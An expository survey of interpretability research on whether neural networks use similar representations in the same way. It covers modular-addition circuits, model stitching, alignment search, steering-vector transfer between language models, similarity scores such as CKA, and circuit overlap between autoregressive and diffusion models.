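A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with numbers that are close together on a circle. Suppose the answer is 10. A circle whose neighbours differ by 2 might narrow the candidates to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and one whose neighbours differ by 7 might narrow them to 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24. Again, only 10 is in both lists. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset.

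They also prove that a few circles are enough. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random and adds up one Clock-style score for each. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer then beats every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for modulus 59 and eight for modulus 5,900. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

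Most of the evidence concerns individual neurons. In transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues replaced the actual values with fitted waves, adding waves in $a+b$ for the transformers' later layers, and accuracy usually did not fall.

These results are compatible with a difference between the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues allow that the two circuits may compute the same features in very different ways, just as two programs can explore a graph by breadth-first search but store their data differently. They attribute much of the dispute over universality to researchers comparing networks at different levels of abstraction.

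The abstract description is also easy to satisfy. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, so any neuron that responds to a single wave is active on one. The more substantive finding is that neurons respond to waves, but this does not establish how the network combines them. One-layer networks without learned embeddings also use about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the predicted logarithmic number.

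### How groups of neurons combine their signals

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a level between the single neuron and the abstract algorithm. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, adding the two inputs before the ReLUs. After training, each neuron had one frequency, and the phase of its output wave (how far the wave is shifted) was twice that of its input wave.

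On the clock face, this doubles the angle, as the Pizza does. A neuron that responds most to midpoints at 210° adds most to the score of 2, because 2 × 210° is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. When the inputs are 8 and 6, neurons tuned to 180° and 240° respond less strongly, and add most to the scores of 0 and 4. These errors fall equally on either side of 2, so the total is highest at 2. He and colleagues found that the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly, which makes the errors cancel. They call this majority voting.

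### One family of shapes

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks more directly. They consider all the first-layer neurons with one frequency as a group and ask what shape their inputs form over all pairs $(a, b)$. Each neuron's input is approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R)$$

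where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the positions of the two numbers on the circle, and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are the neuron's phases. Two shapes can result:

- If $\phi^L = \phi^R$ in every neuron, the group forms a disc with coordinates $(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint.
- If the two phases vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring, with coordinates $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a, \cos\theta_b, \sin\theta_b)$.

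Adding the torus's first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth gives the disc, so the two shapes belong to one family. Neurons of this form cannot produce the Clock's circle, which has coordinates $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ and $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$.

Among hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention both formed mainly discs, as did simpler networks that add the two embeddings. Networks that receive the embeddings side by side formed tori. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

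Their results also make the original measurements weaker evidence for a Clock. Networks that receive the embeddings side by side have low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, like Model B, but they have no attention mechanism to multiply the inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network can add correctly without such a mechanism. The probability that it does so approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows, provided each neuron's two phases are independent, as in the torus.

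On average, gradient symmetry still differs between networks with learned attention and those with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups' results at 0.78, where identical groups would score about 0 and the two most different architectures scored 1.35. They nevertheless describe the two groups as very close on every measure. Individual networks from the two groups overlap, so gradient symmetry cannot reliably classify a single network. They also report that some neurons in networks with learned attention respond partly to a wave in $a+b$, as the Clock requires, but they regard this as a weak extra effect of attention.

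Two shapes in one family can also hold different information. The torus keeps $a$ and $b$ in separate coordinates, so an experimenter could replace $a$ alone by copying two coordinates from another input. The disc has no coordinates for $a$ alone, and it loses the order of the two numbers. When the numbers are exactly opposite, it also loses their sum.

### Which level of description to use

Computer scientists asked when two ordinary programs run the same algorithm long before the question arose for trained networks. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats this as a subjective decision between two extremes. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects both extremes, since adding a comment to a program does not create a new algorithm, and two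 programs may compute the same function even though one is efficient and the other tries every possibility. The paper proposes measuring the distance between programs rather than giving a yes or no answer. An earlier paper with the same title (2008) argues that the right notion of sameness depends on one's purpose. For example, two programs that differ only in how much memory they need may count as the same algorithm on a full-size computer but not on a mobile phone.

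For Models A and B, the answer changes with the level as follows.

| What one compares | Models A and B | What the comparison is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Deciding whether each network can do the task |
| Overall strategy, with several circles that each narrow the answer | Same | Carrying a general explanation from one network to another |
| Shape of the first-layer inputs at one frequency | Nearly the same | Choosing which directions to alter in an experiment |
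| Effect of the difference $a-b$ on the scores | Different | Predicting which sums fail when a circle is removed |

A claim that two networks use a representation in the same way must therefore also state its level of detail, because the result of an interchange intervention depends on the algorithm being tested. If the algorithm's only intermediate variable is the sum $a+b$, both networks could pass, since each must have computed the sum by the time it answers. If the algorithm also includes the midpoint's distance from the centre, and that distance controls the strength of the scores, Model A should pass and Model B should not.

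Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use "interpretation" for an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that definitions of sameness are unworkable without that level. In one experiment they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four programs sort the list and two count its elements. On a scale where 1 means that similarity between representations cannot distinguish two programs, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01. The sorting programs are thus partly alike, which a yes or no answer would not show. One of Sun and Toneva's aims is to let researchers study a small network and apply the explanation to a large one, and differences in implementation may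 not matter for that purpose.

Whether two networks have the same structure also depends on the level at which they are compared. Suppose two networks each place the numbers modulo 59 on three circles of equal size. The CKA between their embeddings is 0 if they have no frequency in common and 0.33 if they share one. Yet both have learned circles and could run the same algorithm on them. Calling their structure the same means ignoring the order of the numbers around each circle, which affects CKA.

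A small network's algorithm may also be a poor guide to how a language model solves the same problem. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The question "What month is six months after August?" has the same structure as 8 + 6 (mod 12), but the model answers it with the base-10 mechanism instead of a separate one for months.

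## How can the use of a representation be compared between two models?

Researchers can rarely reverse-engineer two networks as fully as they have the ones that learned modular addition. But they can move a whole internal state, part of a state, or a single direction from one network into another and observe what the second network does with it. Success shows that the second network can use what it receives. It does not by itself show that both networks use the information in the same way, because the map between them may perform part of the computation.

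### Stitching two networks together

In stitching, a researcher joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. Let $A_{\le l}$ be the sender's layers up to layer $l$ and $B_{>l}$ the receiver's layers after it. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only a small map $s$ between them, called the stitch:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(B_{>l}(s(A_{\le l}(x))),\ t(x)\big)\Big]$$

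The loss $\ell$ measures how far the stitched network's output is from a target $t(x)$. The target is usually the correct answer, though some researchers use a trained network's output. The stitch is normally linear, which limits how much it can compute. If the stitched network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015 for networks that process images. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail the test. They also put forward an "Anna Karenina" hypothesis that all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. Smith, Mannering and Marcu point out in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) that researchers have often taken compatibility to mean that two networks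 capture similar information.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022) stitched small image networks together and reached high accuracy even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. Early and late layers are supposed to do different things, so this was an early sign that stitching can work between dissimilar representations.

### Why one direction is not enough

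Almudévar and Ortega prove that a perfect stitch supports only a one-way conclusion. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's representation, $Z_2$ the receiver's and $Y$ the correct answer, and suppose that the receiver's readout makes the best possible use of $Z_2$. With no limit on the stitch, one that matches the receiver's own performance exists exactly when

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$$

This means that the receiver's representation contains no information about the answer that the sender's lacks. A stitch cannot supply information that is missing from the sender's representation. But it will still succeed if the sender's representation contains much more than the receiver's.

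Suppose one model's state contains the grammatical numbers of both the subject and the nearest noun, and the model chooses the correct verb for all four openings about keys and cabinets. A second model's state contains only the nearest noun's number, so that model is right half the time. Stitching the first model into the second gives a network that is right every time, because the stitch can put the subject's number where the second model's readout normally reads the nearest noun's. Stitching the second into the first lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the subject's number is missing.

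Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a stitch in each direction and divide each stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy. They keep the lower ratio, which is 0.5 in this example. Among the pairs of image-classifier layers described earlier, the two directions most often gave similar results, but for many pairs they differed greatly.

Compatibility also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained to sort images into 100 classes and gave them new readouts for 20 broader classes, leaving the representations unchanged. Pairs of networks almost always scored at least as high for compatibility on the broad task as on the fine one. For example, two networks might be interchangeable for telling fish from flowers but not for telling one kind of fish from another.

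Two models can be stitched successfully in both directions and still use their representations differently. The subject model and the nearest-noun model from the first section both represent the subject's number and the nearest noun's number. A stitch into the subject model can leave the state unchanged, and a stitch into the nearest-noun model can swap the two coordinates. Both stitched networks then choose the correct verb every time, although the original models disagree on half the openings.

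### Stitching networks that rely on different cues

Smith and colleagues built such cases with trained networks. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on images labelled by background colour. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using the images in which both cues agree. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

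The colour network might have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers removed that information. They trained a sender on plain coloured squares and a receiver on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on coloured squares. The receiver alone scored 99.0% on digits. The stitched network scored 100% on the squares at every layer, although neither the images nor the sender's states contained anything resembling a digit.

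The table gives results from larger networks. For the noise sender, Smith and colleagues imitated a network's states instead of using a real one, by drawing a random vector for each class and scattering points around it. In the stylised photographs, local texture no longer helps to identify the object, so a network has to rely on shape.

| Sender and receiver | Stitch at the first block (%) | Stitch before the final classifier (%) | Receiver alone (%) |
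|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into a photograph classifier | 4.8 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Photograph classifier into a birdsong classifier | 15.4 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary into stylised photographs | 58.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised into ordinary photographs | 10.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes largely to clustering. If a sender's states form a tight cluster for each class, the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver already assigns the right class. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each centre. They could even stitch a digit classifier to itself, particularly at the later layers, so that it classified every 7 as an 8 and every 8 as a 9. The stitch must have been doing part of that classification.

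The most striking of these experiments depart from the usual procedure by training the stitch on a different task from the receiver's. The first colour experiment follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that compatible networks need not use the same cues. This result is also consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's proof. On images where colour and shape agree, each determines the label, so the two networks hold the same information about the label but obtain it from different parts of the image.

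A failure to stitch is also hard to interpret. The stylised network may have failed to stitch into the ordinary one because their representations differ, because training did not find a suitable stitch, or because the stylised network was only 56% accurate on its own task.

### Stricter forms of stitching

Another option is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's internal state, ignoring the output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this is too strict and that matching only outputs is too forgiving. In the earlier example of the lean and padded networks, no map from the lean state $(x_1, 0)$ can reproduce the second coordinate of the padded state $(x_1, 10x_2)$, which accounts for 99% of the variation in that state. The stitched network would still give exactly the right outputs, because the padded network's readout ignores that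 coordinate.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a compromise, in which the stitched network has to imitate the receiver's internal states from the stitch up to the next-to-last layer. It also suggests that Smith and colleagues got their results because ordinary stitching ignores invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave a model's response the same. Changing the background colour changes a colour network's answer but not a shape network's. Testing on images in which the colour varies independently of the digit would expose this difference, just as openings with one singular and one plural noun do for the agreement models.

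A simple control is to stitch from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a way to measure how much the stitch itself has learned. If stitching from a random network works nearly as well as stitching from a trained one, the result provides little information about the trained network.

### Model Alignment Search

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole state, so it only needs to find one workable state for each correct output. It can also draw on directions in the sender's state that the sender itself ignores. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, addresses both problems by extending interchange interventions from one network to two. The procedure is as follows:

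1. Give each network $i$ its own invertible matrix $Q_i$, which rotates the network's state and multiplies it by a constant.
2. Choose a number $k$. The first $k$ rotated coordinates are supposed to carry the information that controls behaviour, in the same form in every network.
3. Run network $j$ on one input and network $i$ on another, and copy the first $k$ rotated coordinates from $j$ to $i$.
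4. Rotate the altered state back, let network $i$ continue, and compare its output with the output that the copied information should produce.

For two states of equal size, the swap is

$$\hat{h}_i = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big]$$

where $D$ selects the first $k$ coordinates. Training adjusts the matrices and leaves the networks unchanged. With two networks there are four kinds of swap: from each network to the other, and from each network to itself. The swaps within a network put pressure on its matrix to separate the information that controls behaviour from everything else. Grant then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs and reports the result for the worst kind of swap, so success in one direction cannot hide failure in the other. The method also needs only one matrix per network, whereas stitching in both directions needs $n(n-1)$ maps for $n$ networks.

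Most of Grant's experiments use small networks that learn to count. A network sees between 1 and 20 items, followed by a signal, and must then produce one response token per item. If one network has counted three items and another has counted seven, copying the right coordinates from the first to the second should make the second produce three responses. Grant trained every network to above 99.99% accuracy before comparing them.

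Swapping four of the 128 dimensions was enough to transfer counts between two recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These swaps were about as accurate as swaps within one network. Ordinary stitching on the same networks was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2, which can only produce states that lie in a plane. Stitching needed fewer dimensions because it didn't have to keep the rest of the receiving network's state unchanged.

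Comparing the swaps with similarity scores was most informative for a recurrent network and a transformer. The swaps mostly failed, although CKA and representational similarity analysis rated the two networks' hidden states as more similar than that failure would suggest. Grant's explanation is that a recurrent network carries a running count in its state, while the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so overwriting its state at one step has no lasting effect. A low swap score therefore shows that the two networks use the state at that location differently, but it does not rule out a match elsewhere.

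The scores could also be too low. Representational similarity analysis scored the input embeddings of two recurrent networks as quite different, although swaps between them worked. This was partly due to the use of rank correlation, since the similarity rose almost to its maximum when Grant used ordinary correlation instead.

Grant also trained recurrent networks to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. In each network, swaps could control a single variable that carried the number. But swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less accurate than swaps within a single network. The networks all used a number but apparently encoded it differently, at least if the only maps allowed between them are rotations with a change of scale.

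In a larger test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models predicted the source model's next tokens more accurately than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic model. For the non-toxic models, swaps with each other were not significantly more accurate than swaps with toxic models, so this is not yet a reliable way to detect toxic models.

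### What a successful swap can miss

The basic version of Model Alignment Search treats everything that determines a network's behaviour as one variable, and it cannot distinguish the subject model from the nearest-noun model. The matrices can match the subject's number in one model with the nearest noun's number in the other. Each swap then makes the receiving model produce the verb the source model would have produced, and the score is 100%. The method correctly finds the part of each state that controls the verb, but the two parts describe different nouns.

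In Grant's more specific version, the variable to be transferred is chosen in advance. If it is the subject's number, a swap succeeds only when the receiving model chooses a verb that agrees with the subject of the source sentence. Swaps from the nearest-noun model into itself cannot always do this, whichever coordinates they use, so the worst score falls below 100% and the test distinguishes the two models. As with swaps inside one network, this works only if the test includes sentences for which the rival hypotheses predict different verbs.

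Swaps between models could also produce the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues found after swaps within one network. Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search does not guarantee that the swapped coordinates exclude irrelevant activity. If the maps were nonlinear and unrestricted, Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that a successful swap would mean very little.

### Moving a steering direction to another model

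Steering directions, like the function vectors described earlier, change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a direction from one language model works in another. To get a direction for happiness, for example, they took the differences between a model's internal states on happy and sad prompts. For some concepts they averaged these differences, and for others they used the direction along which the differences vary most.

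They then run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map $T$ from one set of states to the other by least squares:

$$T = \arg\min_{T'}\ \lVert \Lambda_t - \Lambda_s T' \rVert, \qquad v_t = v_s T$$

Each row of $\Lambda_s$ is the source model's state for one text, and the matching row of $\Lambda_t$ is the target model's state for the same text. The map converts the source model's direction $v_s$ into a direction $v_t$ for the target model. Huang and colleagues tested eleven concepts on chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows another language model's ratings of how happy the responses were, from 0 to 10.

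| Steered model | No steering | Its own direction | Directions from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 (Qwen2), 8.92 (Llama3.1) |
| Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 (Llama2), 7.66 (Llama3.1) |
| Llama3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 (Llama2), 7.72 (Qwen2) |

Directions for harmfulness transferred as well. Without steering, at most 4% of any model's responses were harmful. Steering with another model's direction raised this to between 88% and 98%. Transferred directions tended to fail where the model's own direction failed. Qwen2's own direction, which was meant to make it refuse more requests, lowered its refusal score from 2.84 to 2.22, and the directions from the other two models lowered it to 2.54 and 2.20.

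The transferred direction might work as well as the target's own because, in the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fit $T$ to the same texts from which they obtain the direction. If there are fewer texts than dimensions and the source states are linearly independent, some map fits every text exactly, so $\Lambda_s T = \Lambda_t$. This map turns any average difference between the source states into the corresponding average difference between the target states. The transferred direction is then the target model's own direction, regardless of what the two models have in common. Randomly pairing each happy text with another happy text, and each sad text with another sad text, would give the same result. These models have thousands of dimensions, so an exact fit is easy to achieve, and for the seven concepts whose directions are averages, the transferred and original directions had similar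 effects. For instance, steering Llama2's answers towards survival instinct raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.9% to 60.0% with its own direction and to 59.9% or 60.0% with the transferred ones.

A map learned from texts about one concept and applied to another concept is better evidence, because it cannot succeed by copying the target's own direction in this way. Huang and colleagues report that such maps work, and that directions from a model with half a billion parameters can steer one with 7 billion. If so, at least part of the correspondence between the models holds across concepts.

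Successful transfer shows that adding the converted direction has a similar effect on both models' behaviour. This comes closer to measuring similarity of use than a similarity score does. As with steering in a single model, it does not prove that the models normally use the direction, and their later layers may respond to it through different steps.

Fitting the map to internal states instead of outputs makes it less likely to hide differences in how two models use a representation. In the agreement example, the subject model and the nearest-noun model have identical states on the four openings, so $T$ leaves every direction unchanged. Adding the direction for a plural subject changes "is" to "are" in the subject model but has no effect in the nearest-noun model. A stitch trained on the correct verbs could hide this difference by rearranging the coordinates.

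### Do similarity scores register changes in function?

Transfer experiments take a lot of work, and a score such as CKA would be a convenient substitute if it tracked function reliably. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) tested this in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* by deleting groups of neurons from the linear layers of image classifiers. They checked whether similarity scores tracked the resulting changes in the network's own performance, which depends on the information its later layers use, and in how well a new linear decoder could read the damaged representation.

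Every score tested was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. CKA and the Procrustes distance did better on average than scores based on canonical correlation, but their advantage shrank when the scores were compared with the network's performance. This fits Harvey and colleagues' result that CKA measures the average agreement of the best linear readouts over many possible targets. A damaged network's performance depends instead on its existing readout, because it cannot fit a new one.

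Earlier work found similar problems. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ranked pairs of representations by similarity and checked how well the ranking matched differences in behaviour. CKA and scores based on canonical correlation often did poorly, while the Procrustes distance consistently did well. Klabunde and colleagues describe a test in which CKA still indicated high similarity after researchers had removed enough principal components from a representation to lower accuracy by more than 15 percent. Conversely, moving a single input's representation far away in one of two identical copies can bring CKA close to zero, although the classes remain just as easy to separate.

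Some evidence does favor CKA. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision models and found that linear CKA and the Procrustes distance were particularly good at distinguishing trained from untrained networks. But trained and untrained networks differ much more than two trained networks that rely on different cues do.

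### Matching brackets

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied undamaged networks on a task with a known solution. They trained two-layer autoregressive transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. After "[]([]", for example, that bracket is "(", so the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A two-layer transformer can do this by computing each bracket's nesting depth in the first layer and using that depth to find the matching bracket in the second. The trained models seemed to follow roughly this method.

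The models were 16 to 256 dimensions wide, with three random starts at each width. The training strings were nested up to ten levels deep, and one test set contained more deeply nested strings. For each width, Friedman and colleagues compared the vectors that the second layer uses to match brackets by depth, and counted how often two models predicted the same closing bracket.

As the models became wider, CKA between these vectors rose, but the models' predictions on unfamiliar strings agreed less often. Agreement may have fallen partly because the widest models became less accurate on deep strings late in training, and models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. Even so, CKA did not reflect the growing difference in behaviour.

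Friedman and colleagues then looked at other parts of the models and found that similarity between the outputs of the second layer's MLP followed the agreement in predictions most closely during training. This suggests that the MLP influenced the errors more than the researchers expected. But they picked it out after comparing several components, and they did not intervene on it, so its role remains a hypothesis.

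### What each method can establish

The last column of the table shows whether each method would distinguish the subject model from the nearest-noun model if the experimenter used all four openings.

| Method | What success can establish | What it leaves open | Tells the two models apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching in one direction | The sender holds the information about the answer that the receiver's representation holds | Whether the reverse is true | No |
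| Stitching in both directions | Both hold equivalent information about the answer on the test inputs | Whether they rely on the same cues | No |
| Model Alignment Search, all behaviour | Parts of the two states control the outputs and are interchangeable | Whether those parts represent the same property | No |
| Model Alignment Search, named variable | The named property has the predicted effect in both models | Whether a different algorithm would fit equally well | Yes |
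| Transfer of a steering direction | The converted direction has a similar effect on behaviour | Whether either model normally uses it, and through which steps | Yes |
| CKA and similar scores | The two models arrange the inputs in a similar way | What either readout does with the arrangement | No |

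## Do language models with similar representations use them in the same way?

Two language models can give the same answers through quite different internal connections, even when one started from the other's weights. There is less evidence that such models also have similar representations. Most studies of how language models compute an answer do not measure how similar the models' representations are. A recent study of 16 models attempts both, but its tests of how the models use their representations are weak.

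### Turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model

A developer can make a masked diffusion model by taking a finished autoregressive model, letting each position attend to the text on both sides, and continuing to train it on texts with hidden tokens. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models of this kind with their originals. Dream started from Qwen2.5 and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2, and all four models have about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used four tasks:

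- Indirect-object identification: continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- Greater-than: continue "The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year" with a later year.
- Countdown: combine some numbers to reach a target, for example 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8.
- Semantic infilling: restore a missing phrase, such as "fresh vegetables" in a sentence about a chef who chops them and adds them to a soup.

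In the first two tasks, the text before the answer contains everything the model needs. In the other two, each part of the answer also has to fit what comes after it.

For each task, Kong and colleagues took 500 examples that both models in a pair had answered correctly. They altered the context of each example so that a different answer would be right, for instance by changing the names. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between two components, called an edge, contributed to the resulting change in output. This is a cheap approximation to an interchange intervention on every edge. They kept the 1,000 edges with the largest effects in each model and calculated the overlap between the two sets, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

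$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If the sets share $s$ edges, then $J = s/(2000 - s)$, so an overlap of 0.193 means about 324 shared edges. Kong and colleagues also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by their estimated effects. In the table, the arrow runs from the autoregressive model to the diffusion model.

| Task | Pair | Overlap | Shared edges (of 1,000) | Average layer |
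|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
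| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The clearest contrast is on Countdown, where Qwen2.5 and Dream both solved all 500 problems in the comparison but shared only 16 of their top 1,000 edges. The important components were also about 12 layers earlier in Dream. These problems are not typical, however. Qwen2.5 solved 24% of the full set and Dream solved 48%, and only 20% of the problems were solved by both.

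Kong and colleagues also tested the early layers of a diffusion model. They zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked components in layers 2 to 8, which lowered the model's accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%. The control ablations lowered it only to 89.4%, so these early components causally affect the diffusion model's performance. They report no matching ablation in the autoregressive model, so we can't conclude from this experiment that early layers matter more after the conversion.

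### What the overlap between circuits can show

Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models largely keep the inherited circuit for indirect objects. Dream shares about a third of its top edges with Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA shares about a sixth with LLaMA-2, which is low for such a conclusion but still far above chance. A transformer of this size has hundreds of thousands of edges or more, so two random sets of 1,000 would share no more than two or three. But some edges probably matter for almost any text, such as the two top-ranked edges in both LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, which carry the input into the MLPs of the first two layers.

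An ablation also supports the claim. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The shared edges clearly matter, but the control did not match the size of their estimated effects, and edges that rank highly in both models may be stronger on average than edges that rank highly in only one.

The overlap also depends on how the researchers alter the examples. When they swapped the roles of the two names already in the sentence, the overlap for indirect objects was 0.390, about twice the score in the table. The average layer changed much less.

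Semantic infilling does not fit the proposed division between tasks. If diffusion training preserved circuits only for tasks that can be solved from the preceding text, the overlap should be lower for infilling than for identifying indirect objects. In Qwen2.5 and Dream it is slightly higher, at 0.225 against 0.193. In the LLaMA pair, the overlap for the greater-than task is closer to that for Countdown than to that for indirect objects. The shift towards earlier layers separates the tasks better, but its size for infilling is uncertain. Dream's average layer is 3.8 in the main results, which used three denoising steps, but about 10.6 in a separate test with either two or four steps. The shift from Qwen2.5 is therefore either ten layers or three, and the paper does not explain the difference.

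Even models with a perfect overlap can use their representations differently. Suppose that in both agreement models, one attention head copies a noun's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The head attends to "keys" in the subject model and to "cabinet" in the nearest-noun model. The edges into and out of the head are the same, so the overlap is 1, but the head has a different role in each model.

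Conversely, if we copied the subject model and rearranged the heads within each layer, the copy would compute exactly the same function, but edge overlap would fall because many edges would have different labels. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) makes a similar point about neurons, which need not match one by one in independently trained networks with the same function. Edge overlap therefore suits models with a common starting point, such as Kong and colleagues' pairs, and would reveal little about two models trained separately.

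A more direct test would check whether one model's circuit works in the other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare circuits by overlap, and cites earlier work that stresses causal measures, such as how well the circuit for one task performs another. For Dream and Qwen2.5, a causal test would disable every edge in Dream except those that matter most in Qwen2.5, then count how many answers remain correct.

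### How the two types of model copy from repeated text

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, avoided the problem of inherited circuits by training autoregressive and diffusion models from scratch. The models were transformers with one to three layers, 16 attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Both types used the same text, architecture and number of training steps.

The researchers studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that went with it. Their test sequences contained 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again. The tokens had no meaning together, so a model could predict one in the second half only by finding it in the first. The score is the average gain in log-probability for the correct token compared with a sequence that does not repeat:

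$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{repeated}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{not repeated})\big]$$

These are the average scores, in nats (natural-log units), for three training runs of the two-layer models. The last column shows them as the typical factor by which repetition raises the probability of the correct token.

| Model | Visible neighbours | Score (nats) | Factor |
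|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Left only | 2.23 | 9 |
| Autoregressive | Left only | 3.46 | 32 |
| Diffusion | Left and right | 4.39 | 81 |

The diffusion model is worse at induction than the autoregressive model when only the left neighbours are visible. Its advantage depends on both sides being visible, and its score with both is close to the sum of its scores with each side alone. It copies about equally well from earlier and later text, whereas the autoregressive model cannot use later text.

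Both types of model need at least two layers for induction, but their circuits differ. Suppose the sequence contains "seven river lamp" and later repeats the same three words. An autoregressive model can predict the second "river" as follows:

1. At the first "river", a head in the first layer records that the preceding token was "seven".
2. At the second "seven", a head in the second layer attends to positions whose preceding token was "seven".
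3. This head finds "river" and raises its probability as the next token.

The diffusion model has to fill in "seven [hidden] lamp". Every hidden position starts with the same vector, so that vector can't indicate what to look for. The first layer therefore has to add information about the neighbouring tokens at both the hidden position and the visible "river". One head adds information about the token on the left, and another adds information about the token on the right. In the second layer, one group of heads finds a position with the same left neighbour, a separate group finds one with the same right neighbour, and both copy the token at the position they find.

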